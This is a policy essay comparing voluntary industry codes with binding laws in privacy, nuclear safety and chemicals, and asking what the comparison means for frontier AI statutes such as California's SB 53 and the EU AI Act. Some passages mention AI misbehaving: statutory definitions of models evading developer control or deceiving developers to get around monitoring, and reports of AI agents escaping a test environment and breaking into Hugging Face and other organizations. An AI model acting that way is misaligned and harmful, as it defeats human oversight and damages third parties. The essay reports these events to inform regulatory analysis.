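# When binding laws succeed where industry self-regulation fails, and whether the lessons apply to frontier AI

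## Voluntary codes, statutes and the two fields compared

For more than fifty years, companies that handle personal data have worked under a mix of voluntary industry codes and binding laws. Companies that train the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, came under their first binding laws only in 2025 and 2026, after a few years of voluntary commitments. Privacy has the longer record, and people on opposite sides of the argument about AI regulation cite it. Some say it shows that industry rules fail until a legislature steps in, and others say it shows that statutes mostly produce paperwork. Both readings depend on what counts as regulation and what counts as success.

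### Kinds of rule

Self-regulation means that companies or their associations write and enforce their own rules, with no legal penalty for the breach in itself. In 2000, for example, the Network Advertising Initiative, an association of online advertising companies, adopted principles on how its members could track people across websites. A member that ignored them risked losing its membership rather than being fined. However, a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it may be liable for deception under ordinary consumer law.

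A binding statute is a law passed by a legislature, with a legal penalty or remedy for breaking it. For example, the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires the operator of a children's website to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can seek civil penalties from an operator that does not.

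A sectoral statute covers one industry or one kind of data, as the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) does for US medical records. An omnibus statute covers personal data across most of the economy, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. HIPAA generally applies to a heart-rate reading when a hospital records it but not when the maker of a fitness watch does, while the GDPR applies in both cases. The Century Foundation, a US think tank, wrote in 2018 that the underlying difference is the default. In the United States, personal information flows freely unless a specific law restricts it, while in the EU nobody may process it without meeting standards of transparency, legitimate purpose and proportionality.

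Someone also has to act on a breach. An enforcement body is the agency, data protection authority or attorney general that investigates and penalizes violations. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, for example, enforces the GDPR against many US technology companies with European headquarters in Dublin. A private right of action lets affected people sue the violator. Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a person whose fingerprint a company collects without written consent can sue and recover at least $1,000 without proving financial loss. Some statutes have only one of these mechanisms. HIPAA has an agency to enforce it but gives patients no right to sue, whereas BIPA relies on lawsuits and has no agency of its own.

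### The fair information practices

Voluntary privacy codes and privacy statutes have much the same content because both draw on a 1973 report about computerized personal records by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The committee proposed a short code of "fair information practice": no secret databases, a way for people to see and correct their records, no new uses without consent, and a duty on the record-keeper to guard against misuse. It wanted Congress to enact the code for all automated systems that held personal data, including private ones. Congress applied it to federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974 but did not impose it on most companies.

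The FTC later condensed the practices into four. Notice means that a company tells people what data it collects and how it uses that data. Choice gives people some say over uses beyond the one they provided the data for. Access lets them see the data held about them and have errors corrected. Security requires the company to protect the data against loss and theft.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a longer list of eight principles in 1980 with US agreement: collection limitation, data quality, purpose specification, use limitation, security safeguards, openness, individual participation and accountability. According to The Century Foundation, most US privacy law then reduced the eight to two, notice and choice. Collection limitation limits a company regardless of what its customers agree to. Under notice and choice,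 a company can do nearly anything it has disclosed if the customer accepts, and customers usually have to accept the whole policy or go without the service.

The table lists the main privacy laws. The earliest, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, came three years before the committee's report and already gave people the right to learn what was in their credit file and to dispute it.

| Law | Enacted | Main duties began | Reach | Whom it binds |
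|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | 1970 | 1971 | Sectoral | Credit bureaus and similar agencies, and companies that use their reports |
| Privacy Act (US) | 1974 | 1975 | Government records | Federal agencies |
| Data Protection Directive (EU) | 1995 | 1998 | Omnibus | Member states, which had to pass national laws binding companies and public bodies |
| HIPAA (US) | 1996 | 2003 (privacy rule) | Sectoral | Health insurers, health-data clearinghouses, and doctors and hospitals that bill electronically |
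| COPPA (US) | 1998 | 2000 | Sectoral | Websites and online services aimed at children under 13, or that knowingly collect their data |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (US) | 1999 | 2001 | Sectoral | Banks, lenders, insurers and other financial institutions |
| BIPA (Illinois) | 2008 | 2008 | Sectoral | Private companies that collect fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data, with exemptions that include many financial institutions |
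| GDPR (EU) | 2016 | 2018 | Omnibus | Organizations that process personal data in the EU, and foreign ones that sell to or monitor people there |
| California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) | 2018 | 2020 | Omnibus, one state | For-profit businesses above a set size: at first, $25 million in revenue, data on 50,000 consumers, households or devices, or half of revenue from selling data |

The Century Foundation judged that the EU approach had often protected data better than US reliance on market forces, though it noted criticism that companies in some EU countries paid more attention to compliance on paper than in practice. It was writing just before the GDPR took effect, so its judgment concerns the 1995 Directive. Testing that judgment would require evidence of how companies behaved and what harm resulted, which a list of statutes doesn't provide.

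### The frontier AI laws

In frontier AI, by contrast, developers wrote their own safety documents first, and legislatures then based laws on them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) states in its findings that major developers had made such documents an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. The bill therefore made the documents compulsory and set penalties for developers that break their own, an arrangement known as enforced self-regulation.

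SB 53 also defines several terms. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including both the original run and later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The frontier AI framework is the document in which a large developer publishes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

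"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly here as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must report events that meet the definition of a "critical safety incident" to the state.

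New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adopt these definitions almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common regulatory template.

The EU's AI Act covers more providers than the state laws do. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, listed in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have more. The Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that a model has the high capabilities that put it in that class once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It sets no revenue test. The Act also covers more kinds of risk. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*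 (2026) reports that these include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, neither of which appears in the state definitions.

| Law | In force | Whom it binds | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties for those with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | All: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Systemic risk: notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
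| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); more duties for large ones (revenue above $500 million) | Large: framework, summaries of risk from internal use. All: transparency report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Same thresholds; exempts academic research at accredited New York universities | Framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries as in California; incident reports within 72 hours; large developers file a statement of ownership and contacts | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services writes rules | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
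| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit of large developers | Attorney general; the state emergency management agency receives reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Some of these entries differ from other published figures. New York's original bill had penalties of $10 million and $30 million, which older summaries still give. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* records the cut. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier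 AI Developers* (2026). For Illinois, the National Law Review (2026) dates incident reports, transparency reports and whistleblower protection to 2028. The statute applies that date only to the framework and the audit, so the rest takes effect with the act in 2027. SB 53 states no starting date. January 1, 2026 follows from California's ordinary rule for new statutes and appears in Public.Law's copy of the penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

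The EU has two dates because *Article 113* of the Act delayed the power to fine until a year after the duties began. The AI Office spent that year in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission says these talks are still its first choice, with fines or an order to withdraw a model from the market in reserve. As of December 2026, only the EU and California have frontier duties in force, so any claim about the effects of the New York and Illinois laws is a forecast.

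The maximum penalty is far higher in Europe than in California. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million, and at a fixed amount for smaller ones. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to about $600 million in Europe. In California, one violation would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, though several violations could add up.

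The acts also leave a gap in enforcement against smaller companies. A smaller company that crosses the computing threshold must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but in all three states the attorney general's penalty applies only to large frontier developers.

### Coverage, compliance and harm

Three measures apply equally well to a voluntary code and to a statute: how many companies the rule covers, how many of those comply, and whether harm falls.

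The share of an industry that a code or law covers depends on which firms are counted in the total. A trade association can report that all its members follow its code even if most of the industry never joined. The frontier laws raise a similar problem. According to the National Law Review, the Illinois act is likely to reach only a handful of companies today. Those companies may be nearly all of the frontier developers, but they are a tiny fraction of all firms that build AI.

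Compliance rates mean little unless we know what the rule requires. A website can comply with a notice rule by posting a privacy policy that nobody reads, so near-perfect compliance with that rule could do less for privacy than patchy compliance with a limit on data collection. Some duties are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a framework, but someone has to look inside the company to learn whether its staff followed the framework before a launch.

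The rules are meant to prevent harm, which is the hardest of the three to show. Victims of a privacy violation often never learn of it. The Century Foundation recounts how Latanya Sweeney of Harvard bought hospital records, stripped of names, from the State of Washington and matched them against newspaper reports of accidents. She identified 43% of a sample of 81 accident victims. If an insurer or employer had done the same, those people would have had little chance of tracing a higher premium or a lost job to it.

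Known harms are also difficult to interpret. The health insurer Anthem lost the records of 79 million people in 2015 while subject to HIPAA, and the Equifax breach of 2017 exposed the data of more than 143 million Americans although two of the statutes in the table above applied to the company. These cases show that the laws did not prevent every breach, but not how many there would have been without them, and the amount of data at risk was growing throughout. A law can also increase the number of known breaches, as happened after California began in 2003 to require companies to tell people about them.

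The effect of a frontier AI law on catastrophes would be hard to measure because catastrophes are rare. Suppose the chance of one were 2% a year and a law halved it, which would be a very large success. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 82% to about 90%. A decade without one would therefore be likely either way, and would provide almost no evidence about whether the law had worked.

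Near misses are more common, and the state definitions cover at least one kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. But the incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, although state authorities may share individual reports with other government bodies. The authorities' annual reports to governors and legislators, which begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, will describe incidents only in anonymized, aggregated form. A rising total could mean that models have become more dangerous or that developers have become better at noticing incidents.

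## The case for letting industry regulate itself

In July 1997 the Clinton administration set out the case for self-regulation online in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. The White House thought internet commerce would grow fastest if the private sector led and governments mostly stayed out. It expected laws on such a fast-moving technology to be "outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". On privacy, it expected companies to tell customers how they used personal data, customers to favor companies whose practices they liked, and industry bodies to check compliance and settle disputes. A law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), reported that many companies and trade associations had contributed to the document. The W3C (1997), which sets technical standards for the web, welcomed it and said the industry was already active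 on privacy.

The administration did warn that it would reconsider if private efforts failed to protect privacy, and it wanted prompt action on children's data. Congress passed COPPA the following year.

Several people now make much the same argument about AI. Gavoor (2026) argues in *Governing AI Without Agencies* that credible self-regulation can be in frontier developers' economic interest, that the federal government could reinforce it through its software purchasing standards, and that Congress could later write it into law. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, endorsed the paper and suggested following the model of FINRA, the private body that polices US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

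The current White House and the technology trade groups share part of this position, though both want a light federal law rather than no law. In March 2026 the administration proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

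### Knowledge, speed and liability

Supporters of self-regulation point out that companies know their technology better than any legislature does. A regulator writing a rule on testing AI models, for example, has to learn from the developers which tests are informative. In *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, Alyssa Wong grants that self-regulation gives governments expertise they lack, but worries that governments then come to depend on the companies for it.

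Codes are also quicker to change. A US agency usually has to publish a draft rule, take public comments, revise the draft and be ready to defend the result in court. A trade association can amend its code in months. City Journal quotes Gavoor's complaint that regulatory text "ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". For example, if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, California's threshold of 10^26 operations will not cover those models until someone changes the statute.

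Rigid rules can favor large companies. A company with $20 billion in revenue would hardly notice compliance costs of $5 million a year, while a start-up with $10 million might have to close. Large companies can also afford to fight over the details. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, point out that a rich plant owner can impose heavy costs on everyone else who takes part in US nuclear licensing hearings. This is a good argument against some statutes, but it doesn't clearly favor industry codes, because the biggest companies usually lead those too, as Wong notes. The state frontier laws partly avoid the problem by reserving their heaviest duties for large developers.

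Finally, supporters say that careless companies already lose customers, and that people they harm can sue them for negligence or breach of contract under ordinary law. Courts decide these cases after the harm has happened, so nobody has to predict how the technology will develop. Reicin (2023), who runs BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that operates self-regulatory programs, reminds companies in *Industry Self-Regulation* that truth-in-advertising rules also apply to their claims about their AI governance. But customers and courts can punish only the violations they find out about, and many privacy violations never come to light.

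### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The most impressive example of self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the US utilities that owned nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees presents INPO as a surprising success. The title comes from a speech by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told fellow chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee."

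McCarthy meant that another accident anywhere could end the whole industry, because the country had other ways to make electricity. The utilities also shared financial risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, when damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, all reactor owners help pay. Jack Devanney, a commentator who much prefers INPO to the federal regulator, calls this arrangement a suicide pact and says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A plant's record with INPO also affects its insurance rates, and James Ellis, a former head of the institute, lists these rates and numerical grades among the ways it holds plants to account.

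INPO has about 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). Its teams examine a plant's equipment, procedures, training and management, then brief the company's chief executive in front of the managers responsible. By 2010 they had done more than 1,200 reviews, an average of over 16 per plant. INPO grades each plant from one to five. At a closed annual meeting, its president would show all the chief executives every company's grades, by name, a practice one chief executive called "management by embarrassment".

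The embarrassment worked better when the reports were private. INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry, and Rees, who read dozens of them, found the wording so diplomatic that inspectors were plainly softening their criticism. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. Ellis credits the change with making the discussions more candid, though it also means the public can't check the grades.

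Taylor and Wolak recount the case that people in the industry cite most often. INPO repeatedly found that managers at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant would not enforce standards. Follow-up visits, a stern letter to the chief executive and a private meeting achieved little. INPO then convened an industry panel, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement, and their successors made the changes. But INPO has no power to close a plant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, had ordered Peach Bottom shut in March 1987 after learning that control-room operators slept on duty. The plant was still closed when the executives left.

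US nuclear plants produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. Unplanned outages became rarer after the Three Mile Island accident, with the largest reductions at the plants that had been most prone to them. The country has had no comparable accident since.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO, because every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it and there are no non-members to compare. Taylor and Wolak give it much of the credit, but they also list changes at the NRC, shared safety research, mergers that put plants under more experienced operators, and new pricing rules that rewarded owners for keeping plants running. The pricing rules probably explain some of the rise in output, so output alone is a poor measure of safety.

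Membership in INPO is also less secure than it was. In April, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that several nuclear start-ups had balked at joining. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against the whole industry. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices covering pollution, worker safety, transport and emergency planning.

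The codes required companies to have programs and targets but let each company choose its own targets. A company had to reduce waste continually, for example, but could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider checked the reports. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s it had never expelled a member for falling short.

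In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution. They could because federal law had required plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987, before the program began. They followed 3,606 plants at about 1,500 firms through 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity so that a pound of arsenic counted for more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each year and branch of the industry, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved against that benchmark.

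Members improved no faster than non-members. The companies that joined tended to pollute more than others of the same size and type, which fits the worry that poor performers join a code to deflect criticism. In some tests members improved more slowly, but that result was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the evidence that the program did harm is weak. With that control, though, the test could detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

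Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Companies outside the program cut their emissions at least as fast as members did, so an association that reported only its members' reductions would have made the program look like a success. King and Lenox suggest the program may even have helped by drawing public attention to non-members. But they measured only emissions, and members may have done better in other areas, such as accidents or emergency planning.

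By 2002 the industry could reply that the program had changed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, later called the addition of compulsory compliance and auditing "remarkable". Outside audits address the weakness that King and Lenox identified, but King and Lenox's data stop in 1996 and can't show whether the audits reduced pollution. Much depends on what the auditor checks, because a company can have every required procedure in place and still emit as much as before.

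### The conditions for success

A 2021 paper by the business scholars Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, summarized by Reicin, concluded that self-regulation works best among a few similar companies that depend on one another. The number of firms may matter less than the share that joins. About 45 companies operated US nuclear plants in 1995, and the chemical association had roughly 180 members, which is not an enormous difference. But INPO covered its whole industry, while Responsible Care members made up only about a tenth of the firms that King and Lenox studied, though they owned a third of the plants. The utilities also had regulated prices and little competition, so they lost nothing by teaching one another. AI developers compete hard, which Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* undermines the promises any one of them makes alone.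 Antitrust law limits how far competitors can cooperate, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats it as the main legal constraint on self-regulation.

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to start a code. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts. But a shared reputation doesn't give each company a reason to obey the code, because a company that cheats keeps most of the savings and shares the damage to the industry's name with everyone else. Both industries had this problem, but the nuclear utilities had more to lose, since the public could replace nuclear power entirely, and they had inspectors who would notice cheating.

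A breach therefore has to be visible to someone who can respond to it. At INPO, the other chief executives could see breaches, and occasionally the government could too. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its findings to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In the chemical industry, anyone could look up a plant's emissions, but only because a law required companies to publish them. Even then, the association did not punish members whose numbers were bad. King and Lenox doubt that a study like theirs would be possible in most industries.

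Even supporters of self-regulation usually want the law behind it. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Reicin counts the threat of referral to the government as an effective tool, and quotes Maureen Ohlhausen, then an FTC commissioner, whose list of requirements includes active monitoring, effective enforcement and independence from the industry. When the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered an INPO for offshore drilling, its co-chairman William Reilly said it would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

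The kind of legal pressure seems to matter too. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep that commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were also less likely to follow through, which is a problem for self-regulation because they most need to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

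This is a problem for Gavoor's argument that companies regulate themselves partly to keep the government away. Short and Toffel studied single facilities facing penalties, and a whole industry facing a new law may behave differently. But if the pattern carries over, companies are least likely to follow the kind of code they adopt to prevent a bill from passing, unless someone keeps inspecting them after the bill fails.

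## The case for binding statutes

The case for binding statutes is mostly about incentives. Supporters say a voluntary code puts careful companies at a disadvantage and that outsiders can't check who is following it. They add that many of the people at risk aren't the companies' customers, and that companies abandon codes once legislators lose interest.

In 1996, privacy advocates told the FTC that only enforceable rights would deter the worst companies and get enough of the others to take part, according to Rubinstein's *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation*. A few years later, Joel Reidenberg, a law professor at Fordham University, argued that self-regulation had failed and that the United States needed a general privacy law. Hoofnagle's *Privacy Self Regulation* (2005), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, urged the FTC to intervene in online privacy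 as it had in telemarketing, where it had set up a national do-not-call list.

In *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation*, Levine (2023), who headed the FTC's consumer-protection bureau but was speaking for himself, called the United States' reliance on privacy self-regulation a grave mistake. He pointed to constant tracking of consumers, an 18-fold rise in fraud losses originating on social media between 2017 and 2021, and a poll in which eight in ten adults felt they had little or no control over how companies used their data. But these trends have many causes. Levine didn't compare the United States with Europe, which had an omnibus privacy statute throughout, and that comparison would better test whether a law would have helped.

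In AI, the best-known supporter of binding statutes is Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents the bill as a way to create a level playing field for AI developers. Two months earlier, 40 state attorneys general had urged Congress not to block state AI laws. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI research, compared September 2026 to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and thought governments might soon act just as quickly, according to DCNews' *Yoshua Bengio, unul dintre pionierii AI, compară momentul actual al inteligenței artificiale*. That month OpenAI itself called for mandatory national safety requirements after some of its agents went rogue, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

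### Careful companies and their rivals

Suppose two rival developers, each with $10 billion in revenue, are about to launch similar models. Full safety testing would cost each company $20 million and delay its launch. If only one skips the tests, it will launch first and take $100 million in sales from the other. Each company that skips the tests also raises the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, which adds $30 million to each company's expected losses.

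Each company loses $20 million if both test and $60 million if both skip testing. But whatever its rival does, a company is $90 million better off skipping, because it saves the $20 million, comes out $100 million ahead on sales, and bears only $30 million of the extra risk it creates. So both skip and end up worse off than if both had tested, which economists call a collective-action problem.

Fauchet (2026) applies the argument to AI in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, arguing that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind them. Gellman and Dixon (2011) apply it to personal data in *Many Failures*, a report for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum. They argue that if a privacy code really reduced profits, companies that didn't join could profit at the expense of those that did.

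A statute can remove the advantage of skipping the tests by penalizing every company that does so, which is what Wiener means by a level playing field. But it can penalize only the companies it covers. Fauchet thinks US guardrails would be symbolic at best if China and Europe followed different rules, and wants a global agreement.

### Promises that outsiders can't check

Customers can compare the prices of two chatbots but can't see how carefully either company tested its model. A careful company therefore can't easily charge more, because a careless rival can make the same claims. Customers have the same trouble judging privacy. According to Rubinstein, the economists Paul Rubin and Thomas Lenard argued in 2001 that the market was quickly closing this gap in knowledge. Two decades later, 97% of Americans had been asked to agree to a privacy policy, but only about one in five regularly read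 them, according to survey figures that Levine cites.

Competitors can sometimes check one another's conduct. Levine praised the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements, partly because companies bring it complaints about their rivals' dishonest claims. Rivals would find it harder to check a company's data practices or safety tests, which, unlike advertisements, are mostly not public. Levine also said there was no clear consensus on what AI policy should achieve, which is as much a problem for a legislature as for a trade association.

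Many supporters of statutes therefore want independent inspection. Ramos argues in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies that profit from AI shouldn't be the only ones assessing its risks. When California set standards for AI auditors in September 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said the state couldn't expect industry to "grade its own homework", CBS News reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. By contrast, the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House later that month doesn't require them to publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

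In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono replies that the FTC could punish AI companies that break public commitments. This gives a voluntary code some force, but only if the company promises something specific and doesn't later withdraw it. Gellman and Dixon observe that companies usually reserve the right to change their privacy commitments at any time without notice, and that the FTC lacks the staff to police a code covering hundreds or thousands of companies. The staffing problem is much smaller in frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers.

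### Bystanders and short-lived codes

Customers can leave a company whose conduct they dislike, but many of the people at risk aren't customers. In 1997, for example, companies that sold information for identifying or locating people set up a self-regulatory body called the Individual Reference Services Group. The people in the companies' files bought nothing from them and often didn't know the files existed.

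In AI, the clearest recent case is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ramos describes how a group of OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment in 2026, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face couldn't have protected itself through its choices as a customer. Some of the other organizations that AI models broke into that summer never noticed, according to PYMNTS, so they couldn't have complained or sued either.

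The last step in the argument is that self-regulatory codes don't last. In 2000 the FTC asked Congress for a privacy law, but it dropped the request less than eighteen months later. Levine says self-regulatory efforts accelerated after the request and collapsed after the reversal. The Network Advertising Initiative, for instance, was down to two members by 2003. The dot-com crash may explain some of the decline, since it hit online advertising in the same years. But the group revived around 2008, when the FTC became interested again, which fits Levine's explanation better.

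Gellman and Dixon provide much of the evidence for this step, but they explicitly don't advocate regulation in their report. They would also consider a stronger code, with consumer representatives and members who commit themselves and their money for a fixed term. A statute has the advantage that companies can't resign from it. Enforcement can still lapse when an agency's leadership changes, but the duty remains, and a later official can enforce it.

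### When a penalty deters

A penalty gives a company a financial reason to obey only if it makes breaking the law more expensive than following it. Economists usually express this, following Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s, as a comparison between the expected penalty and the gain. A penalty deters a breach if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the enforcement body catches and penalizes the company, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

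Suppose one of the developers with $10 billion in revenue has a 20% chance of being caught. California's law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty for one violation is at most $200,000. The EU's cap is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for this company, so the expected penalty is at most $60 million. The table shows the company's average gain or loss from a small breach that saves it $5 million, and from skipping the safety tests in the earlier example, which was worth $90 million.

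| | Cap of $1 million per violation | Cap of 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty for one violation | $1 million | $300 million |
| Expected penalty at 20% | $200,000 | $60 million |
| Average result of the $5 million breach | Gain of $4.8 million | Loss of $55 million |
| Average result of the $90 million breach | Gain of $89.8 million | Gain of $30 million |

The lower cap, $1 million per violation, deters neither breach. Even if detection were certain, the state would have to prove 25 violations at once, each with the maximum penalty, to match the smaller gain, and 450 to match the larger one. The 3% cap easily deters the smaller breach, but it deters the larger one only if the chance of being caught rises above 30%. Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection can all raise that chance, so they matter more under a high cap than under a low one.

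These figures assume the enforcement body always imposes the maximum. If it imposed a tenth of the 3% cap, the expected penalty would be $6 million, barely enough to deter even the smaller breach.

Telemarketing shows how much enforcing a statute depends on detection. Callers who ignore the do-not-call list risk large penalties, but many are hard to trace, and some route their calls from overseas. According to Levine's speech, the FTC still received 1.8 million complaints about unwanted calls in fiscal year 2022, down from 3.4 million a year earlier.

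The formula also leaves out other pressures on a company. An injunction, a court order to stop doing something, can cost far more than a fine. If half of the developer's revenue came from one model, withdrawing that model would cost it about $14 million in sales a day, and the lost sales would exceed the EU's maximum fine in about three weeks. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

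Bad publicity can cost a company more than a fine, but a company that breaks a voluntary code also faces that risk if someone exposes the breach. A fine mostly hurts shareholders, while the executive who ordered the breach may keep the bonus it earned. Making executives personally liable could deter them even when the fine is too small to deter the company.

Some harms are too big for any penalty to match. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) points out that insurance, compensation funds and similar tools assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. A company worth $50 billion can't pay for a $500 billion disaster, and it faces the same threat of bankruptcy whether a disaster costs $50 billion or $500 billion. The article therefore calls for licensing, independent testing before release, and legal power to halt dangerous work. These measures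 can prevent a disaster without relying on the company's fear of paying for it.

### Objections and replies

Opponents say that statutes go out of date, but supporters can reply that industry codes do too. At the FTC's early workshops, industry representatives warned that privacy rules would stifle a developing market, and Londono raises the related concern that AI rules written in advance are too prescriptive. But Gellman and Dixon found that the standards in early privacy codes were often vague and soon out of date, and that the Network Advertising Initiative didn't update its own until 2008. Legislators can also plan for change. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, although the legislature still has to adopt them.

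*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the Hugging Face hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener blames politics for this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, and signed the narrower SB 53, which Wiener considers a mistake. His explanation seems more likely than the one an opponent could offer, that the law was outdated within its first year, because legislators left out lesser incidents when they wrote the act and defined a critical safety incident as one involving death, bodily injury or a link to catastrophic risk.

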